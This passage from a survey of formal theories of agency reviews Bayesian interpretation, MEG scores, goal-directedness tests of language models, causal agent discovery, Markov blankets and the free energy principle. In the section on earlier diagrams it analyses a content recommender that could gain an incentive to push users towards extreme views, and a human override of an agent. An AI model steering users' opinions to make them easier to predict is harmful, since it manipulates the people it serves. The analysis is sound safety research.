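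- Beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Whenever input i can take the machine from m to m′, ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / Σ_{h,h″} κ(h″, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m). There is no constraint for inputs that the model considers impossible.
- Actions are optimal. ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward in the POMDP.

Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. In their worked example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of hidden state 1. An internal state of 0 therefore represents certainty that the hidden state is 2. From there, the machine takes action 1. Under the model, both hidden states are then equally likely, and input 1 has a probability of 0.2 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of 0.1/0.4 =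 0.25, and the machine's internal state does change to 0.25.

The thermostat meets both conditions too. Its two internal states, one after a "cold" reading and one after a "warm" reading, can be interpreted as certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm. In the POMDP, the sensor is always right, heating makes the room warm a minute later, an unheated cold room stays cold, and an unheated warm room stays warm nine times in ten. Each warm minute adds 1 to the reward, and each minute of heating subtracts 0.5. If rewards lose a tenth of their value per minute of delay, the best policy is to heat when the room is cold and stop when it is warm, which is what the thermostat does.

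Other interpretations fit equally well. An observer can relabel the hidden states "sensor reads cold" and "sensor reads warm" without changing the mathematics, or can reward the thermostat just for following its rule. If a hot-water bottle on the sensor makes the thermostat falsely believe the room is warm, the interpretation is still consistent, because the conditions don't refer to the real room. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) builds on this approach and states that the observer, not the system, chooses the interpretation map.

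The conditions exclude some interpretations. Suppose the sensor in the POMDP misreads one time in ten. After a minute of heating, a "cold" reading must be a mistake, since heating always works. After a minute without heating in a room that was certainly warm, the same reading leaves an even chance that the room is now cold. The thermostat has too little memory to distinguish these histories, so both put it in the same internal state, which cannot represent two different beliefs.

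Exact Bayesian updating is a demanding requirement, and Biehl and Virgo do not claim that it is realistic for living things. A mouse that updated its beliefs only approximately would not meet it.

### Beliefs and goals together

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, again start from outward behaviour, but assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs. They describe the system's beliefs and goal together as a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and returns observations, along with a success signal that the system never sees. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if the system's policy maximises the probability of succeeding at least once there.

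This has an odd effect on how beliefs change. Suppose an agent's first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to room X, and otherwise fails and leads to room Y. The rooms look the same. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. To succeed at least once, the agent should choose B, which guarantees this, whereas A leaves the probability at 0.9. But Bayes' rule gives a credence of 0.9 in X, and an agent that started afresh with that credence and tried to succeed would choose A.

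McGregor and colleagues solve this problem with "value-laden filtering". The agent updates on its actions and observations, and also on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even though it has no evidence of that and may have succeeded. In the example, it becomes certain that it is in Y and chooses B. They prove that if a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after any possible history the rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way.

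An observer can also describe the same agent as having a goal that it can achieve only once. Ordinary Bayesian updating then works, and the agent thinks it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there. So one observer can say that the agent is certain of Y and another that it has a credence of 0.9 in X, and no behaviour would show which is right. An observer must therefore fix the goal before inferring the agent's beliefs.

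The theorem can fail for agents with limited memory. For example, a driver who must turn off at the second of two identical exits, but cannot remember whether she has passed the first, will fail if she always turns or never turns. If she turns with probability 1/2 at each exit, she succeeds a quarter of the time. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a version of this problem to show that value-laden filtering cannot always describe the best policy available to an agent with limited memory.

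### How much a goal helps prediction

An all-or-nothing test of optimality is a poor fit for a mouse that only usually finds the cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the test with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

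The observer starts with a causal graph and chooses which variables count as decisions. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, she finds the most random policy that achieves it. Together these policies cover every degree of competence while assuming as little else as possible. The score comes from whichever of them best predicts the system's actual policy π:

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′} E_π[Σ_D (log π′(D | inputs to D) − log(1/n_D))],

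where the sum runs over the decisions D, and n_D is the number of options in each. For a single decision, π′ chooses option d with a probability proportional to e^(β·EU(d)). A β of 0 means random choice, and a higher β means more reliable pursuit of utility.

Suppose the cheese is to the left or right of the mouse, which goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The expected log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function.

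If the utility function is unknown, the observer searches a class of utility functions for the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the versions for known and unknown utility functions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent must cross from one top corner to the other without being blown off a cliff along the top edge. In one experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four and measured an optimal policy for each width.

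| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Easier goals mostly gave lower scores, because more policies do well at them and success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to achieve them. In the first row, the search found no utility function as good as the true reward. This can happen because the search used a neural network, which may get stuck before it finds the best one.

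In the other experiment, the agent sometimes acted at random. When it did so on one step in ten, it scored only 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At one step in two, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 seems very steep for an agent that acts correctly nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that MEG assumes an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent erred just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume exactly this kind of error, so the two methods could disagree about the same agent.

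MEG also does little to settle whether the thermostat's goal is a warm room or a warm sensor. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if one variable screens off a decision from a later variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variable as towards the later one. A single switch setting affects the next reading only through the temperature around the sensor, so the thermostat scores at least as high for that temperature as for the reading. If the sensor is accurate, the two scores are the same.

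### Measuring language models

*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance increasingly useful for predicting AI agents. But a low score on a measure like MEG could mean that a system is not pursuing the goal or that it is bad at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model with what it could have done:

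goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

For instance, if a model would build a 15 cm tower of blocks by choosing at random and an 18 cm tower with full effort, but actually builds one of 17 cm, it scores 2/3. Each model's abilities were estimated from subtasks, such as measuring one block with a noisy ruler. Most models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. All of the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

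Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internal activity, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the layout. When the maze had a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map from the model's internal activity, including its own position and the goal, and its moves broadly agreed with that map. This agreement is much looser than Biehl and Virgo's consistency, but it is evidence about beliefs that behaviour alone would not give.

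Inspecting a system's internals does not always reveal its goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Networks can implement the same goal in many ways, though a classifier given data from the running networks might have done better than one given only their weights.

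### Giving a rock a goal

Orseau and colleagues can avoid classifying a rock as an agent by comparing goal-based explanations with simpler ones. "It wants to stay here" perfectly predicts the behaviour of a resting rock, but so does "it does nothing", so the goal adds nothing. Someone could also invent a goal of producing exactly the outputs that a system produces. Stating that goal takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour directly, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it no advantage.

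If a rock has one internal state and one possible output, it satisfies Biehl and Virgo's definition, because it is an optimal solution to any problem with one hidden state and one action. McGregor and colleagues also include the rock, since every system is optimal in a teleo-environment where success does not depend on what it does. They prove the stronger result that each deterministic system is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment, one where any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible from then on. No random policy is uniquely optimal, because the deterministic policies it mixes must do equally well.

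McGregor and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that behaviour can distinguish agents from everything else, but it challenges only tests that treat all goals alike. A goal of acting exactly as one does would be useless to Dennett's observer, who would already have to know the behaviour to state the goal. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet be used to determine which attributions are better, and suspect that the answer involves agents' limited resources.

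MEG gives the rock a score of 0 because it has only one option, which leaves nothing to predict. The score is also 0 for any utility function whose value a system cannot affect, so a thermostat with a cut heater wire is not goal-directed towards the room's temperature. But every deterministic system gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. The observer has to choose these variables, though, and a poor choice can hide a real goal.

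Rajcic and Søgaard try to revive the objection with the example of a mouse that will fall into a nearby black hole whichever way it moves. Random behaviour then gets the mouse there as well as any other behaviour would. This is less of a problem than they suggest, because when every policy has the same expected utility, MEG predicts only random choice and the score is 0.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. It is unclear whether the mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The same problem arises in CliffWorld, where the agent with four goal squares always headed for the nearest ones. The utility function that best predicted its behavior rewarded only those squares, so MEG scored that function higher (35.4) than the reward the agent was actually optimal for (18.9). Theorems about inferring rewards show that such ambiguity is common.

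Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system and that measuring it shows only how well a model fits the system. Dennett could accept most of this. The observer chooses the variables and the candidate goals, but once she has chosen them, it is a matter of fact whether "it wants the cheese" predicts the mouse's behavior better than a coin toss.

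## Agents as systems that would adapt to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that charges the most profitable price fits this definition because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe does not fit it. The rock's behaviour matches the goal of stopping the water, but the rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

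The philosophers Charles Taylor and Larry Wright had a similar idea much earlier. In their account, as summarised by Koons (1998), a behaviour B happens for the sake of a goal G if B tends to bring about G and happens because of that tendency. Kenton and colleagues test the "because" by changing whether B brings about G and seeing whether B still happens.

Kenton and colleagues think their definition improves on the method of Orseau and colleagues, in which an observer considers only what a system actually does and might therefore mistake an accidentally optimal system for an agent. That method can already rule out the rock, but it could still make this mistake with anything whose behaviour happens to suit a simple goal and is hard to describe otherwise. Kenton and colleagues add that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that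 no goal could shorten it.

### A mouse on the ice

The paper's first worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), ends up in one of the outer squares (X), and gets a utility of 1 if the cheese is there and 0 if not (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of landing on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

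The ordinary causal graph is D → X → U, and it would be the same for a clockwork mouse that always went right. A mechanised causal graph adds a variable for the mechanism that sets each of these. M_X is how slippery the ice is, M_U is how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and M_D is the mouse's decision rule. Each mechanism variable has an arrow to the variable it sets, and mechanism variables can also have arrows between them.

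Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that someone puts the mouse on the ice again and again, and that it learns only from earlier trials. Moving the mouse by hand in one trial is an intervention on X. Changing the ice in all the trials is an intervention on M_X, which the mouse can learn about and adapt to. An experimenter can measure the rule the mouse follows by watching many trials after it has stopped learning.

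| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Chance of cheese after choosing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that adapts chooses right in the top and bottom rows and left in the other two, while the clockwork mouse always chooses right.

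### Finding the decision and the utility

The discovery algorithm starts from the six variables without any labels for decisions or utilities.

1. Draw the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds the other four fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. She finds D → X, X → U and the arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. She also finds M_X → M_D and M_U → M_D, because the mouse changes its rule when either the ice or the cheese changes. Neither the ice nor the cheese responds to the mouse's rule.
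2. Find what matters for its own sake. For an arrow from M_W to M_V, she stops W from affecting anything further along and checks whether M_V still responds to M_W. If she hands out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse lands, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice. M_X → M_D therefore fails. U affects nothing else in the graph, so M_U → M_D passes.
3. Check that the rule responds because of its effects. She now stops V from affecting anything and checks that M_V no longer responds. If the mouse lands on a random side whatever it chooses, moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its rule, so M_U → M_D passes again. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both tests terminal.
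4. Label the variables. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility, and X is only a means to the cheese. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The experimenter had to include the cheese among her variables, but she did not have to know in advance that the mouse was choosing anything or that it liked cheese.

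### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The next time the thermostat reads "cold", it turns the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat still responds to the temperature, but its switching rule has not changed, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adapts their definition to make agency a matter of degree, similarly describes the thermostat as having no model of outcomes beyond what is implicit in its design.

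However, the designers would probably have chosen a different rule if they had known about the heater. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. An experimenter will find an arrow from the heater's mechanism to the switching rule only if they change the heater before the design work. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight because they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

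Defining agents by how they would adapt also helps with a question that MEG could not settle, whether a thermostat's goal is a warm room or a warm sensor. The same switching rule could come from designers or from learning. Designers who want a warm room would reverse the rule if the heater cooled the room instead, even if the sensor's next reading no longer depended on the room, so the room's temperature is the utility. A thermostat could also learn the rule by keeping whichever one produces the most "warm" readings. If those readings stopped depending on the room, a change in the heater would not affect which rule it learned, so the reading is its utility.

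### Evolved and trained systems

If the process that produced a system counts as part of how it adapts, many systems qualify as agents. In the comments on *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum post by zac_kenton announcing the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from representing a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that evolution under other conditions would have given people a different reflex, so the reflex can be traced back to a decision by evolution. He said the same of the ant. But he also wanted a notion of "proper agents", which can adapt without evolving again or being redesigned, and which would include humans but probably not the ant.

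*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, makes this a matter of degree. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, they point out, whereas a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They propose using interventions on different timescales to measure how quickly and how well a system adapts. The thermostat would then count as adapting over the years it takes to design a new model, but not over one winter. This seems better than arguing about whether the designers are part of the thermostat, since the modeller only has to state a timescale.

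In reinforcement learning, a training process adjusts a policy to get more reward, and engineers often freeze the policy afterwards. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy, because only retraining would change what it does. This reasoning fits a program that has learned its way through one maze better than it fits a language model, which may take a different route without retraining if someone tells it in a prompt that the exit has moved.

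Whether that model has changed its policy depends on what a policy covers. If it covers every possible history, including those that contain the message about the exit, the policy is the same as before. But by that standard the mouse has not changed its policy either, because "learn where the cheese is, then go there" could be one fixed rule for its whole life. The test therefore has to distinguish learning from acting. As Abel and colleagues observe, whether a fixed policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one decides to count.

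According to *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action only if the system learned to produce it in response to an internal state, and learned this partly because that state was correlated with something in the environment. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition, but a thermostat does not, and nor does the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin answers that it is unappealing to call the thermostat and the plant agents, but admits that this is not a full defence.

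Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are still too weak, because they include AlexNet, a network that learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's answers do not affect which picture comes next. Butlin therefore also requires that the system learn to use its outputs' effects on its later inputs, as a game-playing program does when it gives up points now to reach a position worth more. Kenton and colleagues' test seems easier to pass. AlexNet's training process passes it, even though each decision ends with a single answer. If the trainers had rewarded different labels, the process would have produced a different classifier, and if the score had not depended on the label at all, there would have been nothing to adapt to.

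### Mistakes in earlier diagrams

Researchers use causal graphs with labelled decisions and utilities to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. Kenton and colleagues show that a graph without its mechanisms can give the wrong answer.

For example, a system that recommends content and earns utility from clicks may push users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and other researchers proposed basing the system's utility on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In their graph, the user's later opinions had no effect on this utility, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to influence them. But if engineers fit the model to past users' clicks, as they often do, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore the policy that the system learns. The system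 would then be adapting to the way it influences people. The original conclusion may still hold if the engineers build the model differently, but the 2021 graph does not show how they built it. Kenton and colleagues advise trusting such an analysis only if no mechanism except a decision's has incoming arrows.

Another example is a system with two components, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. If the critic's estimate for the chosen action is Y and the actual reward is R, the critic's utility is −(R − Y)². An estimate of 5 followed by a reward of 4 gives it −1. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano privately questioned such analyses because it seemed reasonable to draw this system as a graph with the critic as the only agent. The standard analysis of that graph implies that the system is not trying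 to influence the reward, which is absurd for a system built to get reward.

The discovery algorithm finds two agents, because the actor adapts its rule too, aiming for a high Y. This corrects the graph, but Kenton and colleagues still lack a way to describe what two agents jointly try to influence. A graph of the same system with fewer variables shows a single agent that does have an incentive to influence the reward.

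"Discovering Agents" corrects a graph by Langlois and Everitt of an agent whose actions a human can override. Their graph had an arrow from the override to the agent's policy, which implied that the agent could see, before acting, whether the human would override it. In the mechanised graph, the agent's decision rule depends on how the human tends to override it, but the agent does not observe the override before each decision.

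### What the experimenter needs

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers exactly the right decisions, utilities and agents, but only under strong assumptions. After every intervention, each agent must choose the best available policy and break ties consistently. Without consistent tie-breaking, the mouse that lands on a random side might change its rule for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents must be able to learn about these changes. The abstract of the journal version (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) limits the claim to a given set of variables and certain assumptions.

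The theorem also assumes that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which rules out false positives by stipulation. The theorem shows that the algorithm can recover the labels of a game that fits the assumptions, but it can't show that a bacterium or a company fits them.

Merely detecting a decision requires less. The graph must include the utility or a variable on a causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some available intervention must also change which policy is best for the agent, and the agent must be able to respond to that change. A mouse could fail the test if it is not hungry or never finds out that the cheese has moved.

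Measuring a rule exactly would take infinitely many trials. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, which seems too optimistic for the basic algorithm. Twenty variables make only 380 ordered pairs, but the experimenter may have to test each pair at every setting of the other 18 variables, which is 262,144 settings even if each variable has two values. When there are too many variables, zac_kenton suggested merging some of them. He expected the merged variables to still show whether there are any agents, but not how many.

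In a LessWrong comment on *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that we often cannot intervene on real mechanisms, and that a mechanism we know only through its effects is a product of the modeller's imagination. Everitt answered that the experiment need only be possible in principle, because its main value is to make informal arguments precise. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it leaves much less hope of discovering agents from data.

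### Too many agents and too few

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller has marked some variables as mechanisms. Without those marks, it finds no agent in essentially the same model. MEG avoids this problem by using ordinary causal graphs, and it gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. However, the score depends on the situations the system encounters, and they suggest that interventions might help distinguish real goals from ones that only happen to predict behaviour in those situations.

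Everitt replied to a similar complaint from Carey that repetition shows which variables are mechanisms. Suppose a gambler plays a slot machine twice. Her rule for the second play depends on what she won on the first, which depended on the machine's odds. If the modeller leaves out the first play, an arrow runs directly from the odds to her rule. The odds and the rule are the mechanisms, and the individual bets and winnings are the ordinary variables. Leventov objects that people can change their rule in response to a single event, and that others can anticipate this. The plays and the rule may then not be cleanly separable.

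The algorithm can also identify surprising things as agents. If a modeller includes a thermometer and the accuracy of its readings but leaves out the designer's blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as a decision aimed at accuracy. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable because somebody decided to make that kind of thermometer.

The definition can also merge separate agents. A human and a robot that share a utility function count as one agent, even if only the human knows what she wants and the robot has to infer it from her behaviour. Kenton and colleagues accept that this is wrong and suggest that a future version might distinguish the two by what each can remember.

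Finally, the algorithm can miss an agent that benefits from its reputation. For example, a café might choose how good to make today's coffee, with better coffee costing no more to make, and a customer might decide whether to come in before she can taste it. The quality of today's coffee cannot affect today's takings, so the algorithm treats the café's choice as chance. But the usual quality of the coffee affects the customer's habits, which affect the café's takings. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents do not exploit this kind of influence, and leave open which agents would learn to do so.

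## Agents as bodies with a physical boundary

In Kenton and colleagues' method, the experimenter has to choose the variables before she can discover any agents. A cell's boundary seems to depend less on her choices, because the cell has a membrane, spends energy repairing it, and dies if the repairs fail. Barandiaran and colleagues already required an agent to make its own boundary in this way. Other researchers have tried to define such a boundary mathematically, so that anyone who measured the system carefully enough would find the same one.

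### Markov blankets

Most of these attempts use the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. It is a set of variables that, once we know them, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If x is the inside, y the outside and b the blanket, then

P(x, y | b) = P(x | b) · P(y | b).

Someone who knows b can learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside.

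In a causal graph without loops, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows to) and its children's other parents (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*).

In the thermostat's causal graph, the room's current temperature affects the reading, which affects the switch, which affects the heater, which affects the temperature a minute later. Another arrow runs directly from the current temperature to the later one, because a warm room stays warm for a while. We also assume that any part can occasionally fail.

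The switch has one parent, the reading, and one child, the heater. The heater has no other parents, so the switch's blanket is the reading and the heater.

The current temperature has no parents. Its children are the reading and the later temperature, whose other parent is the heater, so the current temperature's blanket consists of the reading, the later temperature and the heater. The heater belongs there because it affects what can be inferred about the current temperature from the later one. Suppose the room was equally likely to be cold or warm, the sensor is right nine times in ten, and it reads "cold". A minute later the room is warm. If the heater was on, the room was initially cold with probability 0.9. If the heater had failed, a cold room could not have warmed up, so the room must have been warm all along and the reading was wrong.

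### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to define what separates a living thing from its surroundings. His theory, as summarised in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021), divides the world into external, sensory, active and internal states. The sensory and active states make up the blanket. External states do not directly affect active or internal states, and internal states do not directly affect sensory or external states. In a thermostat, for example, the reading is sensory, the heater is active and the switch is internal.

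Friston then interprets the internal states as encoding a probability distribution q over the external states. The free energy is

F = −log P(b) + D(q(y) ‖ P(y | b)).

The first term, called surprise, is large when the blanket is in a state it rarely occupies. D measures how far q is from the correct distribution given the blanket, and is zero if they match. According to the theory, a system with a Markov blanket behaves as if it were reducing F once it has settled into a steady pattern of activity.

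For example, suppose a thermostat can represent degrees of belief and its reading is the whole blanket. In the long run it reads "cold" one time in ten, and when it does, the room is cold with probability 0.8. If a "cold" reading arrives while the thermostat gives even odds that the room is cold, the surprise is 2.30 (using natural logarithms) and the divergence D is 0.22, so the free energy F is 2.53. The thermostat can reduce F through perception, by raising its credence that the room is cold to 0.8, which brings D to zero and F to 2.30. It can also act by turning on the heater, and if the next reading is "warm", the surprise is only 0.11.

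The same long-run distribution therefore supplies beliefs and something like preferences, though it is debatable whether expecting warm readings amounts to wanting them. Some of Friston's followers apply this idea widely. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Kirchhoff and others that treats any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent, which optimises the evidence for its own existence. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) gives individual neurons their own blankets, within those of the systems they compose. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein argue in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* (2019) that the mind's boundary is also nested and sometimes extends into the environment.

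### Borders in the model and borders in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues object that these writers have mistaken a feature of the model for a feature of the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for simplifying calculations in a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries. The success of Pearl blankets as tools is not evidence that Friston blankets exist.

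In the thermostat graph, both the switch and the room temperature have Markov blankets. Pearl's rule finds the blanket of the variables we have already chosen as the inside, but it gives no way to choose them.

Friston's best-known demonstration has a similar gap. In 2013 he simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that act on nearby particles through Newtonian and electrochemical forces. He drew a graph of the electrochemical influences, took the eight most densely connected nodes as the inside, and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. The blanket formed a layer around them that looked like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising when the forces are short-range and the particles densely packed. They also point out that he gave no reason for leaving the Newtonian forces out of the graph. Including them might have produced a different membrane.

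They conclude that Friston's followers can either keep the original concept, which does not determine where organisms end, or add assumptions about the world, in which case the boundary depends mostly on those assumptions.

In *The empire strikes back* (2021), Maxwell Ramstead replies that both kinds are simply Markov blankets in different mathematical settings, one static and the other changing over time. Ramstead adds that we can still learn from the free energy principle if we read it as a modelling tool. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction and its dangers, but see a continuum between the two interpretations. Ramstead's second point seems right, but if the blanket is a modelling tool, the modeller is again drawing the boundary, and the theory loses the claim that made it attractive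 here.

### Why an interface need not be a blanket

There is also the mathematical problem that Pearl's rule applies to graphs without loops, whereas an agent that senses the results of its own actions is part of a loop. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) notes that the intuitions behind Friston's theory originally came from the loop-free case.

Aguilera and colleagues tested the theory on some of the simplest systems with loops. Each variable drifts back towards its average, responds in proportion to the others that affect it, and receives random noise. The inside and outside influence each other only through sensory and active states. If those influences are weak, the inside and outside are independent given the blanket only if this quantity is zero, to a second-order approximation:

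H = −(C_ys · C_xs + C_ya · C_xa) / 4ς².

Here C_ys is how strongly the sensory state s affects the external state y, and the other C terms follow the same pattern for the internal state x and the active state a. The noise level is ς². If all four influences are 0.1, the correlation between inside and outside after controlling for the blanket is about 0.005. Some correlation remains because the blanket's past states affected both sides, and its present state is an incomplete record of them.

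A correlation of 0.005 would hardly matter to a biologist, and Aguilera and colleagues agree that very weakly coupled systems have approximate blankets. The theory's other requirements are a bigger problem. To connect a system's behaviour with free energy, Friston needs to rule out certain circulating flows between the four groups of states. In these systems, that means that if one group affects another, the second must affect the first equally. Organisms rarely meet this condition, because they depend on asymmetric exchanges to keep their insides different from their surroundings.

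Even when a system meets these conditions, the theory describes only the average direction of change over all the histories that could have led to the blanket's present state, whereas the actual system has just one history. Aguilera and colleagues give a two-variable example in which the system spirals towards a resting point while the average direction points away from it.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, concedes that the derivations by Aguilera and colleagues are largely correct but denies that they refute the free energy principle. He accepts that the version of the theory based on states is wrong for some simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time would still work. Aguilera and colleagues studied only linear systems with weak influences. They doubt that systems with stronger influences, or nonlinear systems,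 would fit the theory any better, but leave this to future work.

### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, ask what a system would lose if it knew less about its surroundings. They first divide the world into a system and an environment, and choose a timescale and a starting distribution over their joint states. They measure the system's "viability" at the end of that time as

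viability = Σ p(x) log p(x), summed over the system's possible states x.

This is the negative of its entropy, so it is high when the system is reliably in one of a few states. A living bacterium has low entropy because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms are alive.

Next they scramble the initial correlations between system and environment by replacing the joint distribution p(x, y) with p(x) · p(y), then let both evolve as before. The resulting drop in viability is the value of the information. Finally, they look for the partial scrambling that removes as much information as possible without changing viability. The remaining information is "semantic", or meaningful, because the system's continued existence depends on it.

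In their worked example, an agent starts in the middle of five locations in a row and knows which one contains food. It moves towards the food, eats if it comes within one step, and almost certainly dies if it goes too long without eating. Knowing one of five equally likely locations takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the middle three locations, so it needs to know only whether the food is far left, near or far right. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so knowing which is true takes 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent.

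Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, which is information about its environment that it needs to keep existing. For example, a bird that has hidden food for the winter may starve if someone moves it to a different forest. A rock moved to another field is no more likely to crumble within a year, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be much the same an hour later. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also propose searching for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information. This could locate agents automatically, but they leave the method for future work.

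This approach doesn't need a Markov blanket or a division into sensors and effectors. It still depends on the observer, because the scientist chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and reply that continued existence is a condition for achieving almost any goal. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder is a problem for their approach. If the system is the bee, its knowledge of the intruder has negative value, which they would interpret as a mistake, but if the system is the hive, the same knowledge may have positive value. The search for the best boundary might select the hive, even though the bee also looks like an agent.

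### Critch's boundaries

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wants a definition of living systems that decision theorists can use. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) he divides the world at each moment t into an environment E, an inside V (the "viscera"), and a boundary with a passive part P and an active part A. The environment mainly controls P, and the viscera mainly control A. He calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" and measures how much leaks through it in each direction:

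infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

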